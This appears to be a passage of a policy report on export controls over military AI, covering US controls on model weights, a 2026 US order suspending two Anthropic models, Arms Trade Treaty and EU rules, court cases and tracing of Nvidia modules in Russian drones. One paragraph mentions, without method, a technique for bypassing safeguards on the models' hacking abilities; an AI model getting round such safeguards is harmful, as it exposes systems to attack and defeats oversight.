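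China's test is the broadest on paper. An exporter must apply for a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been notified by officials that the item may endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. The 2024 regulations also allow the commerce ministry to extend controls to foreign-made products that contain specified Chinese items. Most of the parts in Russia's V2U drone are Chinese, so the ministry could use these powers to control much of the drone's supply chain.

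Suppose the maker of the module tells its government that C will put the modules into munitions. An EU government could not use the military catch-all, because C is not under an embargo, and would need a national measure. Britain could act only if C was on its list of countries. US officials would look for a rule that named C or its customers, or for grounds to write a letter. Chinese officials could decide that the sale endangered China's interests. All four governments have some power over the module, but only the Chinese test requires no particular fact about C.

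### US controls on model weights after November 2026

US law briefly had a list entry for AI models themselves. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. It had its own foreign direct product rule, so some models trained abroad also needed a US licence. *The open weight paradox* quotes the main exemption, which excluded any model whose weights were already published.

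BIS never enforced the rule. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the general compliance date as 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days before then that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes 4E091 and most of the old rule's other provisions.

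No entry on the US export control list now covers a model's weights merely because the model is large or capable. This changes little for most military models, since a narrow target-recognition model, for example, would have fallen far below the earlier threshold.

The older routes to a licence requirement remain. Weights can need a licence as software or technology for a listed item, and a model made for a weapon can fall under the munitions rules. End-use controls apply to unlisted models, and BIS can require a licence by letter. Mayer Brown also mentions a holding category that lets BIS publish a control on an emerging item before it has a permanent entry.

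BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. The rule covers chips and products that contain them. It can make training a large model abroad harder, but it does not require a licence to send a finished model to a customer.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, a US AI company, offers its Claude models as a cloud service and does not release their weights. On 12 June 2026, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend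 access to Fable 5* (2026).

The concern appeared to be a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the letter contained no specific details of the threat that could be used to check it.

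Lutnick's letter relied on two existing powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The government had often sent such letters to chip firms about particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter used a power tied to a few countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says such letters are not new but calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

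A deeper legal problem was that export law normally applies when something passes from one person or country to another, and Anthropic's customers received only answers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's long-standing position, taken in several advisory opinions, that no export occurs when foreigners use software on a US server without being able to download it or receive its code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it.

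The treatment of foreigners inside the United States raised a further difficulty. Under US law, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this requires a "release" of the technology, and that BIS has not treated potential access as a release. The government could answer that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay argues that this answer is unconvincing because people can also recover source code, with effort, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat handing over that version as a deemed export.

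Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a listed item. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers. Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff use Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

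A government used one letter, and no new legislation, to stop a commercial model from operating anywhere for more than two weeks. It is doubtful that the government had the right to do this, but the company complied at once, and a firm that depends on the government's goodwill may well do the same next time. This is strong evidence that governments have the means to act on AI exports.

The legal doubts would also be smaller for most of the systems that matter here. Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's computers, whereas a target-recognition model for a loitering munition has to run on the munition. The supplier therefore normally hands over a copy, which would fit the ordinary meaning of "export".

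### Open models and electronic transfers

The same order showed how easily customers can find a substitute. Lawfare reported that the day after Anthropic disabled its models, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any company could download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but its release gave foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable an alternative that US officials could not withdraw once downloaded.

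Once a developer publishes a model's weights without restrictions, the model is normally in the public domain and exempt from licensing, however dangerous it is, so anyone may send it anywhere. The government may have had a chance to control the first publication, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's paper, but requiring a licence for later copies would achieve little. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

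Buyers can also arrange their work so that nothing controlled crosses a border. Suppose C's engineers download an open vision model trained on everyday photographs, buy aerial images from a firm, hire people in C to label them and adapt the model themselves. The open model is exempt and the raw images are unlisted. The finished model meets the ML21 test because the engineers modified it for a weapon, but they made it inside C and exported nothing until they sold the munition. B's licensing office might therefore never receive an application, even if it applies every definition correctly.

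Even when the rule is clear, authorities may not see a firm send a controlled model abroad. Customs officers have no shipment to stop when a model goes by email, so SIPRI expects enforcement to depend on specialised audits and digital forensics, which look for traces of a transfer after it has happened. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, writes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

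General-purpose models create a kind of transfer that the lists' drafters did not plan for. An analysis in Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that US rules control, including defence data, for users whom the provider may be unable to identify. Classification depends on the exporter knowing what it is sending and to whom, but a chatbot's provider learns what an answer contains only after the model has produced it, when the user may already have it.

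## Deciding whether the export must be refused

A government can usually refuse an export licence without legal difficulty, because few outsiders can force it to approve an arms sale. When ministers want the sale to go ahead, the licensing officer has the harder task of working out whether any rule obliges the government to refuse. UN embargoes and the Geneva Conventions apply almost everywhere, the Arms Trade Treaty applies only to its parties, and EU members also follow EU criteria.

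### Buyers under a UN embargo

The officer has the least discretion when a Security Council arms embargo applies. The Council adopts these embargoes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and they bind every UN member, including states that have never joined an arms treaty. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), in *Export Control*, call them the only binding international instruments that prohibit all UN members from sending arms to specific recipients. Fourteen were in force during 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*.

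An embargo can also cover more than weapons. The Council's 2011 resolution on Libya barred the direct or indirect supply of arms and related materiel "of all types", along with technical assistance related to military activities. An officer could conclude that this wording covers a target-recognition model without first deciding whether a file is a weapon. The ban on indirect supply matters when the buyer is only an intermediary. If the Council had imposed such an embargo on the armed group in state E, C could not lawfully sell munitions to D knowing that D would pass them on to the group.

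Some states break embargoes. SIPRI found clear evidence of arms transfers to embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen in 2025, and of banned North Korean exports to Russia. The UN Security Council appoints expert panels to monitor compliance, but they cannot stop a shipment. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto a new embargo, so a buyer that one of them supports may never face one.

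### What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

Article 2 of the *Arms Trade Treaty* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) covers eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. It has no category for autonomous weapons, but a weapon in one of the eight categories is still covered if software picks the target.

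Whether Article 2 would cover C's loitering munition depends mainly on the munition's design and range. Parties must define the first seven categories at least as broadly as the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme, did when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. The Register's missile category started at a range of 25 kilometres and included remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles. A munition with a range of 40 kilometres would therefore probably count. A backpack-portable one with a range of 10 kilometres might not, unless the exporting state chose a broader definition.

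Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement from a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, warns that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may fall outside it, depending on how each state interprets the categories. Bolton and Zwijnenburg made much the same point about robotic weapons in *Futureproofing is Never Complete* (2018). The experts who review the UN Register have since reaffirmed that it covers uncrewed systems that meet its definitions. But according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), a British member of the expert group reported that the Register does not capture smaller uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities.

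Article 3 adds ammunition and munitions that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver. A loitering munition too small to count as a missile might still come under this article if an armoured vehicle or a combat aircraft launched it.

### Whether a model is a part or component

B's target-recognition model is not a weapon in any of the eight categories. If B's firm sells it separately, the treaty can cover it only through Article 4, which applies to parts and components exported "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon. States have not agreed whether a file can meet that description.

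An officer who thinks it can would first point out that the munition cannot find a target without the model, which C's engineers install just as they install the camera. Control Arms' *Parts and Components* (2026) describes parts and components as the elements that make up a complete weapon system, which fits a model as well as a fuse. The officer could add that the treaty aims to reduce human suffering, and that Article 5 encourages parties to apply it to the broadest range of arms. If models were exempt, a firm could email the element that makes the weapon dangerous, and the treaty's tests would apply only to the airframe's supplier.

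A colleague who disagreed would argue that "form" and "assemble" suggest a kit of physical parts, and that the model does not enable C to assemble anything, since C still needs an airframe, a motor and a warhead. Articles 2 to 4 also never mention software or technology. The Wassenaar munitions list had separate entries for both long before the ATT negotiations, so the negotiators could have copied that example if they had wanted to include them.

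This narrower reading fits the text better when the firm sends only the model. The broader reading becomes much stronger if the firm ships the model on a guidance unit, because the unit is plainly a physical part. Even then, the firm could argue that a guidance unit alone does not provide the capability to assemble a munition.

B can settle the matter in its own law. If its control list copies the Wassenaar entry for military software, and its licensing rules apply the treaty's tests to everything on the list, B's officials would assess the model whichever reading of the treaty is correct. But a party that left models out of its law would be hard to accuse of breaking the treaty.

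Many parties to the treaty may not control even ordinary parts. According to Control Arms, only 53 had reported doing so by 2025 in their mandatory initial reports on their national systems. The true number could be higher, because governments rarely update those reports. Nijs (2026), an official of the treaty's secretariat, counts 94 initial reports and only eight updates in the presentation *Status of Reporting*.

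Parties could amend the treaty to cover software or agree to interpret it that way, but neither is close to happening. When some delegations raised AI at a working group meeting in March 2026, others warned against focusing on new technology while many states were still struggling with small arms and parts. The parties' annual conference in August asked the group to keep discussing the treaty's scope.

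### Prohibited exports and overriding risk

If the treaty covers an item, the officer begins with Article 6. The risk assessment in Article 7 applies only if Article 6 does not already prohibit the export (SIPRI, 2021).

Article 6 contains three prohibitions. A party may not authorise a transfer that would violate a UN embargo or another binding Chapter VII measure. It also may not authorise a transfer that would violate its obligations under other international agreements, particularly those on the arms trade. Finally, it must refuse a transfer if it knows, when deciding whether to authorise it, that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes. These rules apply to transit and brokering as well as exports.

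The third prohibition depends heavily on what "knowledge" means. If it meant certainty, governments would almost never have to refuse, because nobody can be certain how a buyer will use a weapon. When Switzerland and Liechtenstein joined, they declared that a state has knowledge if reliable information gives it "substantial grounds to believe" that the crimes would occur. On this view, an unconfirmed allegation would not be enough, but C's officials would have to refuse if C were a party and had good evidence that D was already using similar munitions to attack apartment blocks and meant to continue.

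Most sales instead require an assessment under Article 7. The officer assesses whether the export would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether anyone could use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, or an offence under the treaties on terrorism and organised crime that the exporting state has joined. The assessment must include the risk of serious violence against women and children, including gender-based violence. The officer then considers measures that might reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, the state must refuse the export.

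The treaty does not define "overriding". Switzerland and Liechtenstein interpret it to mean that harm is more likely than not, even after measures to reduce the risk. New Zealand declared that it would refuse an export if there was a "substantial risk", which sounds like a lower threshold. These declarations appear in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty*, the official record of who has joined. If officials put the chance of a serious violation at 30%, the Swiss interpretation would permit the export and New Zealand might well refuse it.

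"Overriding" could also mean that the risk must outweigh the export's benefits. Officials must consider whether an export would contribute to peace, so a government might argue that this benefit outweighs a serious risk to civilians. That interpretation gives ministers wide discretion, because they can nearly always describe a sale to an ally as good for stability.

The assessment of peace and security is the closest the treaty comes to a rule against destabilising exports. Under this assessment, a party must refuse a sale only if the party itself finds an overriding risk. Officers who disagreed about whether the 500 munitions were destabilising would also disagree about whether that risk exists.

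AI complicates the IHL assessment. If a munition misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, that error is not automatically a serious violation, but a commander who sends the munition into a town knowing that it often misidentifies buses this way may well commit one. To judge that risk, the officer would need D's record in earlier wars and test results from surroundings like those in which D plans to fight.

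The answer could also change after delivery. If the supplier sends an update that lets the munitions select targets without an operator, the officer's assessment no longer describes the weapon. Under Article 7, a party that learns something new is only "encouraged" to reassess the licence. Control Arms told the March meeting that reassessment was not optional, which is hard to support from the text alone. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, no delegation took up the subject. B's officials could avoid the problem by licensing each update separately or by setting an expiry date on the original licence.

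### Diversion, records and reports

Article 11 requires states involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. The exporter has to assess the risk and consider ways to reduce it, for example by examining the companies involved or asking for more documents. The article lists refusal as a possible measure but, unlike Article 7, does not set a level of risk at which the exporter must refuse. A party that discovers a diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other states.

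Under Article 12, each party must keep records of its export licences or actual exports for at least ten years. Article 13 requires an initial report on the party's laws and then an annual report on arms exports and imports, due by 31 May. Governments may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

All these duties apply only to complete weapons in the eight categories, not to munitions under Article 3 or parts under Article 4. So even if B's model counts as a component, the treaty does not require B to assess the risk of its diversion, record its export or report it. If an investigator found the model in wreckage in state E, B might have no record of where it had gone, and would not have broken the treaty by failing to keep one.

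The treaty had 118 parties when its annual conference opened in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). They include France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and, since 2020, China. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in 2013 but gave notice in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Russia and India never signed. Israel, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed without ratifying, so several leading makers of military drones have no duties under Articles 6 and 7.

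Reporting is weak but has not collapsed. By 27 August 2026, 70 of the 115 states that had to report on 2025 had done so, or 61%. The rate for 2015 is 87%, but governments have had ten years to send in late reports for that year. Nijs gives rates for the same stage of each cycle, which are fairer to compare. They were 72% for 2015 and between 54% and 64% for every year since.

*The 2026 Report* (2026) by ATT Monitor, which tracks the Arms Trade Treaty, found that the reporting rate and the share of meaningfully transparent reports were both at their lowest for 2024. Late filings may still raise the reporting rate. The increase in secrecy is clearer, with governments withholding 30% of their reports for 2025 from the public, up from 8% for 2015. According to Control Arms, 63% of states have submitted every report due.

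### The duty to ensure respect for the laws of war

States outside the ATT still have duties under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which almost every state has joined. Article 1 is the same in all four, so lawyers call it common Article 1. In it, the parties undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. This plainly requires a state to control its own forces. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether it also requires a state to do something about the forces of others, including its arms customers.

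The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the conventions, takes the wide view. In its 2016 commentary, it argued that a state must not encourage or assist violations by others and must do what it reasonably can to prevent and stop them. Under the first duty, it said, a state must not supply weapons if it expects the recipient to use them to violate the conventions. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave this view some support in a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank. It found that every party to the conventions must ensure compliance with them, whether or not it is involved in a particular conflict.

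The US government rejects the wider interpretation. Its State Department legal adviser said in 2016 that the United States promotes respect for the laws of war among its partners as a matter of policy, but does not accept that common Article 1 obliges it to do so. Critics of the ICRC's view also rely on the negotiating history. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven argued in 1999 that the negotiators were mainly thinking about a state's own forces and population.

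The two sides are closer on arms exports than on the article as a whole. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had a duty under common Article 1 not to encourage violations by the rebels it backed in Nicaragua. Knowingly sending weapons for use in such violations is hard to distinguish from encouraging them. Héau and colleagues go further, tracing the ATT's rules on IHL directly to this article. A state that denies any wider duty to prevent other states' violations could still accept that it must refuse these sales. If it made them anyway, it might also be responsible under a separate rule on helping another state to break the law.

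Common Article 1 has an advantage over the ATT for AI, because it contains no list of goods. If B knew that an army was using its model to hunt civilians, B could not defend a further sale by arguing that a file is not a component. But the article creates no licensing system, sets no risk threshold and does not require governments to keep records. It also concerns only how people fight. An export could start an arms race without anyone violating the laws of war, and the article would give the exporter no reason to refuse.

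### The EU's eight criteria

EU governments assess arms exports against eight criteria in a legally binding Common Position, which they adopted in 2008 and amended in 2025.

| Criterion | What officials consider | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exporting state's international commitments, including embargoes | Must refuse if the export would break them |
| 2 | Human rights and IHL | Must refuse if there is a clear risk of internal repression or serious IHL violations |
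| 3 | Tensions or conflict inside the destination country | Must refuse if the export would provoke or prolong conflict, or aggravate existing tensions |
| 4 | Regional peace and stability | Must refuse if there is a clear risk of aggression or of a territorial claim by force |
| 5 | Security of member states and their allies | Must take into account |
| 6 | The buyer's conduct, including on terrorism and international law | Must take into account |
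| 7 | Diversion or unwanted re-export | Must take into account |
| 8 | Whether the buyer can afford and absorb the arms | Must take into account |

The criteria suit military AI better than the ATT does. They apply to the EU's common military list, which follows Wassenaar's and includes specially designed software, so an officer need not decide whether the model is a component. The criteria also cover listed dual-use items if there are serious grounds to believe that the armed forces or internal security forces will use them, but they would not cover an unlisted computing module.

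A diplomat who chaired the EU's working group on arms exports told the ATT meeting in March 2026 that the EU refuses exports when there is a "clear risk", while the treaty's standard is an "overriding risk". Under the EU's wording, governments have less room to weigh danger to civilians against diplomatic benefits. Criterion 4 is also more specific than the treaty's reference to peace and security. If D has promised to retake a border province and wants loitering munitions suited to an offensive, an EU government would have trouble justifying the sale.

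Each member government nevertheless decides on its own licences. Members consult one another about refusals and share a confidential database, but the EU's Court of Justice has almost no power over foreign policy and cannot act as a general court of appeal for arms licences. Officials also have many decisions to make. Member states issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026).

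Joint production further weakens case-by-case assessment. Control Arms reports that states in the multinational F-35 fighter programme often use a single licence to allow exports of large quantities of parts over many years. SIPRI notes that the 2025 amendments strengthened the EU's language on risk assessment but also aimed to make joint production easier.

### What judges have decided

Campaigners have gone to national courts to enforce these duties. Judges have been more willing to examine how ministers reached a decision than to make the decision for them.

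In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), a British group challenged licences for arms to Saudi Arabia, which was leading a bombing campaign in Yemen. UK policy required ministers to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk of a serious violation of international humanitarian law. The Court of Appeal found their process irrational and therefore unlawful, because they had not tried to establish whether earlier coalition strikes had broken the law. The court left the new decision to ministers, who reviewed the earlier strikes, concluded in July 2020 that any violations were isolated incidents, and began to grant licences again. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

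The same reasoning would help someone challenging an AI export. If D had already used similar munitions, a court could require officials to examine the results before predicting what D would do with 500 more, but the officials could still approve the sale.

For a time, a Dutch court went further and barred exports of F-35 parts to Israel. The Netherlands had issued an open-ended licence for the parts in 2016, and a warehouse in the country supplied them to several air forces, including Israel's. Three organisations sued over the war in Gaza and lost at first. In February 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel's F-35s were being used in serious IHL violations and gave the government seven days to stop the exports.

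The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because that was the minister's task. The court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the export ban in place meanwhile. If the minister found a clear risk, the exports could not in principle continue. The ruling meant the government could not rely indefinitely on a licence from 2016, which matters for any supplier still sending parts or software under an old licence.

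The British High Court was more reluctant to intervene in exports for the same aircraft. In September 2024, the UK suspended about 30 licences for Israel because of a clear risk of serious IHL violations, but it kept supplying parts to the shared F-35 pool from which Israel could draw. Ministers argued that suspending those exports would disrupt the whole fleet and harm international peace and security. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the court rejected a challenge to this exception. The treaty duties the claimants relied on were not part of domestic law, and the judges left the decision about a multinational defence programme to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

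The British exception shows how heavily a government can weigh peace and security against the danger to civilians. It also shows that a party to the ATT may face little domestic enforcement if its parliament has not written the treaty's duties into national law.

States can also sue one another. Nicaragua asked the ICJ to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel, relying partly on common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. In April 2024, the court declined to issue an emergency order, noting that the value of Germany's licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. But it did not dismiss the case, and it reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. This supports the view that arms exporters have duties under the conventions, but the court did not specify when those duties require a refusal.

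None of these cases was decided on an issue involving AI. The claimants also knew what the government had licensed and where it was going, which challengers of an AI export might not. B's licence for a model might never become public, and C might have no court willing to hear the case.

### Who must refuse in the invented case

At the time of licensing, D is under no embargo, and nobody knows of any plan to commit war crimes or pass munitions to the group in E.

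| Rule | A's computing module | B's model | C's munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN embargo | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| ATT | Not a party | Must assess the export if the model counts as a component | Not a party |
| Common Article 1 | Bound, but no known violations | Bound, but no known violations | Bound, but no known violations |
| EU criteria | Do not apply | Apply only if B is an EU member | Do not apply |

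On these facts, none of the three governments is required to refuse the export. The EU criteria do not bind A or C, which cannot be EU members because every EU member has joined the ATT and they have not.

A has no treaty duty specific to arms transfers. Its Wassenaar membership is a political commitment. It may refuse the export if its own law gives it power over the module. The United States and India are in a similar position because they belong to Wassenaar but not to the ATT.

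Of the three, only B might have to refuse the export under a treaty on the arms trade. It would have to refuse if the model came under Article 4 and B's officials found an overriding risk, or if B were an EU member and they found a clear risk of the kinds described in the first four criteria. Otherwise, B may refuse under its own law. Its officials would also have to consider D as well as C, the immediate buyer, because C will build the weapons but D's forces will use them.

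C may refuse as well. It ships the finished weapon and probably knows the most about the sale, but like A it has no treaty duty specific to arms transfers. It would have to refuse a second order if the Security Council had since embargoed D. If D had instead used the first 500 munitions to attack civilians and clearly intended to do so again, common Article 1 would give C a strong legal reason to refuse, though perhaps no court or foreign government could force it to.

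## Tracing components, software and models after export

C would have to refuse D a second order if it knew that D was using the munitions to attack civilians. C can learn this only if someone finds the first 500 munitions or their remains. *Tracing* means identifying an item by its markings or other features and following its sales from the maker as far as the records go. Investigators have a workable method for tracing hardware, but only parts of one for software and models.

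### From the wreck to the last known owner

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) is an independent organisation that traces weapons in war zones, with money from the EU and the US government. According to IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), published by a London research institute, CAR has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. A full trace has five steps:

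1. Investigators go to the weapon, photograph it, record the date and place, and interview the forces that hold it.
2. They take it apart and record the markings on each component, such as the maker's name, serial number and date of manufacture.
3. They send the maker a trace request with the markings, the photographs and the circumstances of the find. CAR gives companies 28 days to reply, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*.
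4. If the maker names the distributor that bought the component, they ask the distributor who bought it next, and so on down the chain.
5. They name the last owner they can document. The item left authorised hands at that point or later.

The fifth step needs care because a trail can end when someone diverts an item or when a firm does not reply. The first step matters more than it may seem. Conflict Armament Research does not base its investigations on social media pictures, because their origin is hard to verify and they often do not show the markings.

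Markings can help investigators work out when a component was sold and who previously owned a weapon. In April 2023, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found a voltage converter in an Iranian-designed Shahed drone with a manufacturing date between 9 and 15 January of that year. The part had reached the battlefield within about three months of being made, so it must have been sold recently. In north-east Syria, CAR found the same added mark on many different weapons that Islamic State forces had used in attacks on prisons. It concluded that the weapons had once had the same owner, which it believes was the Syrian National Army and which no manufacturer could have identified.

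Most trace requests go unanswered. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that the organisation sent 3,087 requests to governments, manufacturers and dealers between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 formal responses, or 40%. Tracing an item through a chain of sales takes several replies. If each of three successive firms had an independent 40% chance of answering, investigators would complete only about 6% of such chains. Companies respond no more often when campaigners write to them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Products of over Western companies repeatedly found in Russian weapons* records 53 responses from 224 companies whose products a report had identified in Russian equipment. These were requests for comment, which take less work to answer than requests that require a search of sales records.

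The markings may also be false. According to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), an article about the organisation's findings, more than half of the identified components in North Korean missiles were counterfeit, and researchers also found counterfeits in Russian and Iranian weapons. The company named on a counterfeit part has no record of selling it. Counterfeits also make totals by country less reliable. In 2024, CAR linked 75% of the foreign electronic components it had documented in a North Korean missile to US companies, but those companies may not have made every part that carries their names.

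A trace can be useful without identifying the last owner. *Ukraine's drone whisperers*, published by The Record, quotes a Conflict Armament Research investigator as saying that four models of Russian missile used the same satellite navigation module, built from the same components. Governments could disrupt production of all four by cutting off those components, even without knowing which dealer supplied them.

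### Ukraine's database and the UN panels

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes what it finds in Russian weapons. Its War & Sanctions database contained 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries on 13 November 2026, according to lawyer Mitch Jackson's *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026). The service hopes publishing these records will help its partners identify the foreign technology Russia depends on and block its supply (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026).

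A typical entry covers only the first two steps of a trace. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, with a photograph, the manufacturer's name and the country of its headquarters. It gives no serial number, date of manufacture or buyer, and includes a request for information about the supply chain. The service may have secret evidence, but an official in another country could not start investigating a particular sale from this page.

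Jackson found nine records listing Nvidia as the manufacturer, spread across several drones and a cruise missile. These records do not show how many modules reached Russia, because one record can represent a single recovered module or a type that Russia installs in thousands of weapons. Ukraine, as a party to the war, also has an interest in tighter controls, although a manufacturer can check a photograph of its own product.

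UN expert panels have more formal authority, because the Security Council asks states to cooperate with them. In 2021, the panel on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters. It said the munition was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in Libya, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. The panel could still treat the munition's arrival as a matter for the arms embargo, which applied whether or not the weapon was autonomous.

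A UN panel lasts only as long as the Security Council renews its mandate. In January 2024, CAR examined a missile that had struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and determined that North Korea had made it. UN monitors reached the same conclusion in April. By then, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, and its mandate ended on 30 April. Eleven governments later set up a monitoring team outside the UN, without a Council mandate. The Council has no embargo on arms sales to Russia, so no UN panel is responsible for tracing the chips in Russia's own drones.

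### The Molniya drone

The Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is among the best-documented cases of an AI module in an exported supply chain. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these were the first deaths Ukraine has documented from such a drone.

Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, and that some of the AI-equipped drones exploded in the attack while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. This left investigators plenty to examine. Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that the modules in the reporters' photographs were Jetson Orin computers, which largely removes the worry about counterfeits.

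The sale of these modules is much harder to trace. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, and no published account names the buyer or the dealer that sent the modules to Russia. In a related case, OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that Nvidia released the version found in the missile about a year after closing its Russian offices, so the module cannot have been left over from earlier direct sales. Nvidia replied that used Jetsons are available from many resellers.

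Trade records can help somewhat in tracing components. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from the research group C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including an older kind of Jetson, entered Russia through Hong Kong dealers in the last five months of 2023. These figures show that Nvidia products could still reach Russia in quantity, but they do not link any shipment to the Molniya or, as Jackson notes, prove that every shipment was unlawful.

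A Jetson computer found in a drone proves very little by itself about who or what chose the target. It can run target-recognition software, but schools and factories use the same computer for other work. The V2U drone carries one, and United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator can also fly the drone by hand over a mobile network.

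Ukrainian experts relied on three further facts. The first is that the drones were not transmitting any radio signals. Together with the lack of antennas, this makes remote control during the attack very unlikely, but the drones could still have been simpler machines flying to preset coordinates. The second is that the module stored terrain photographs, which also fit that explanation because a drone can use them purely for navigation. The third is the code, which the experts said showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognise and attack. The code is the best evidence that software picked the aim point, but the Ukrainian side examined it and outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian description.

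| Claim about the Molniya | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| It carried an Nvidia computer | Photographs from two similar wrecks, and Nvidia's confirmation | Strong |
| A particular dealer diverted the computer | None published | None |
| No operator steered it to the target | No antenna and no radio signals, according to Ukrainian experts | Strong if their account is accurate |
| Software chose the aim point | Their reading of the code | Fairly strong, but outsiders have not confirmed it |

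Another gap is that the New York Times article did not cover the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. An earlier find makes the Ukrainian account more believable. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had described another Molniya with only a camera and a computer. The fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the case in November 2026 and found no credible evidence that the reporting was false. It withheld a rating because Russian forces had not confirmed the account, which they are unlikely to do during the war.

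If the Ukrainian account is right, a person chose the petrol station as the Molniya's destination but software selected the target there, so the Molniya meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. An export official who wanted to prevent another attack would still not know which dealer supplied the computer or who trained the model.

### What each layer leaves behind

An AI model can be harder to trace after export than a computing module, because the module can keep its serial number through repeated sales, while someone can copy the model repeatedly without leaving a record in the file of who copied it.

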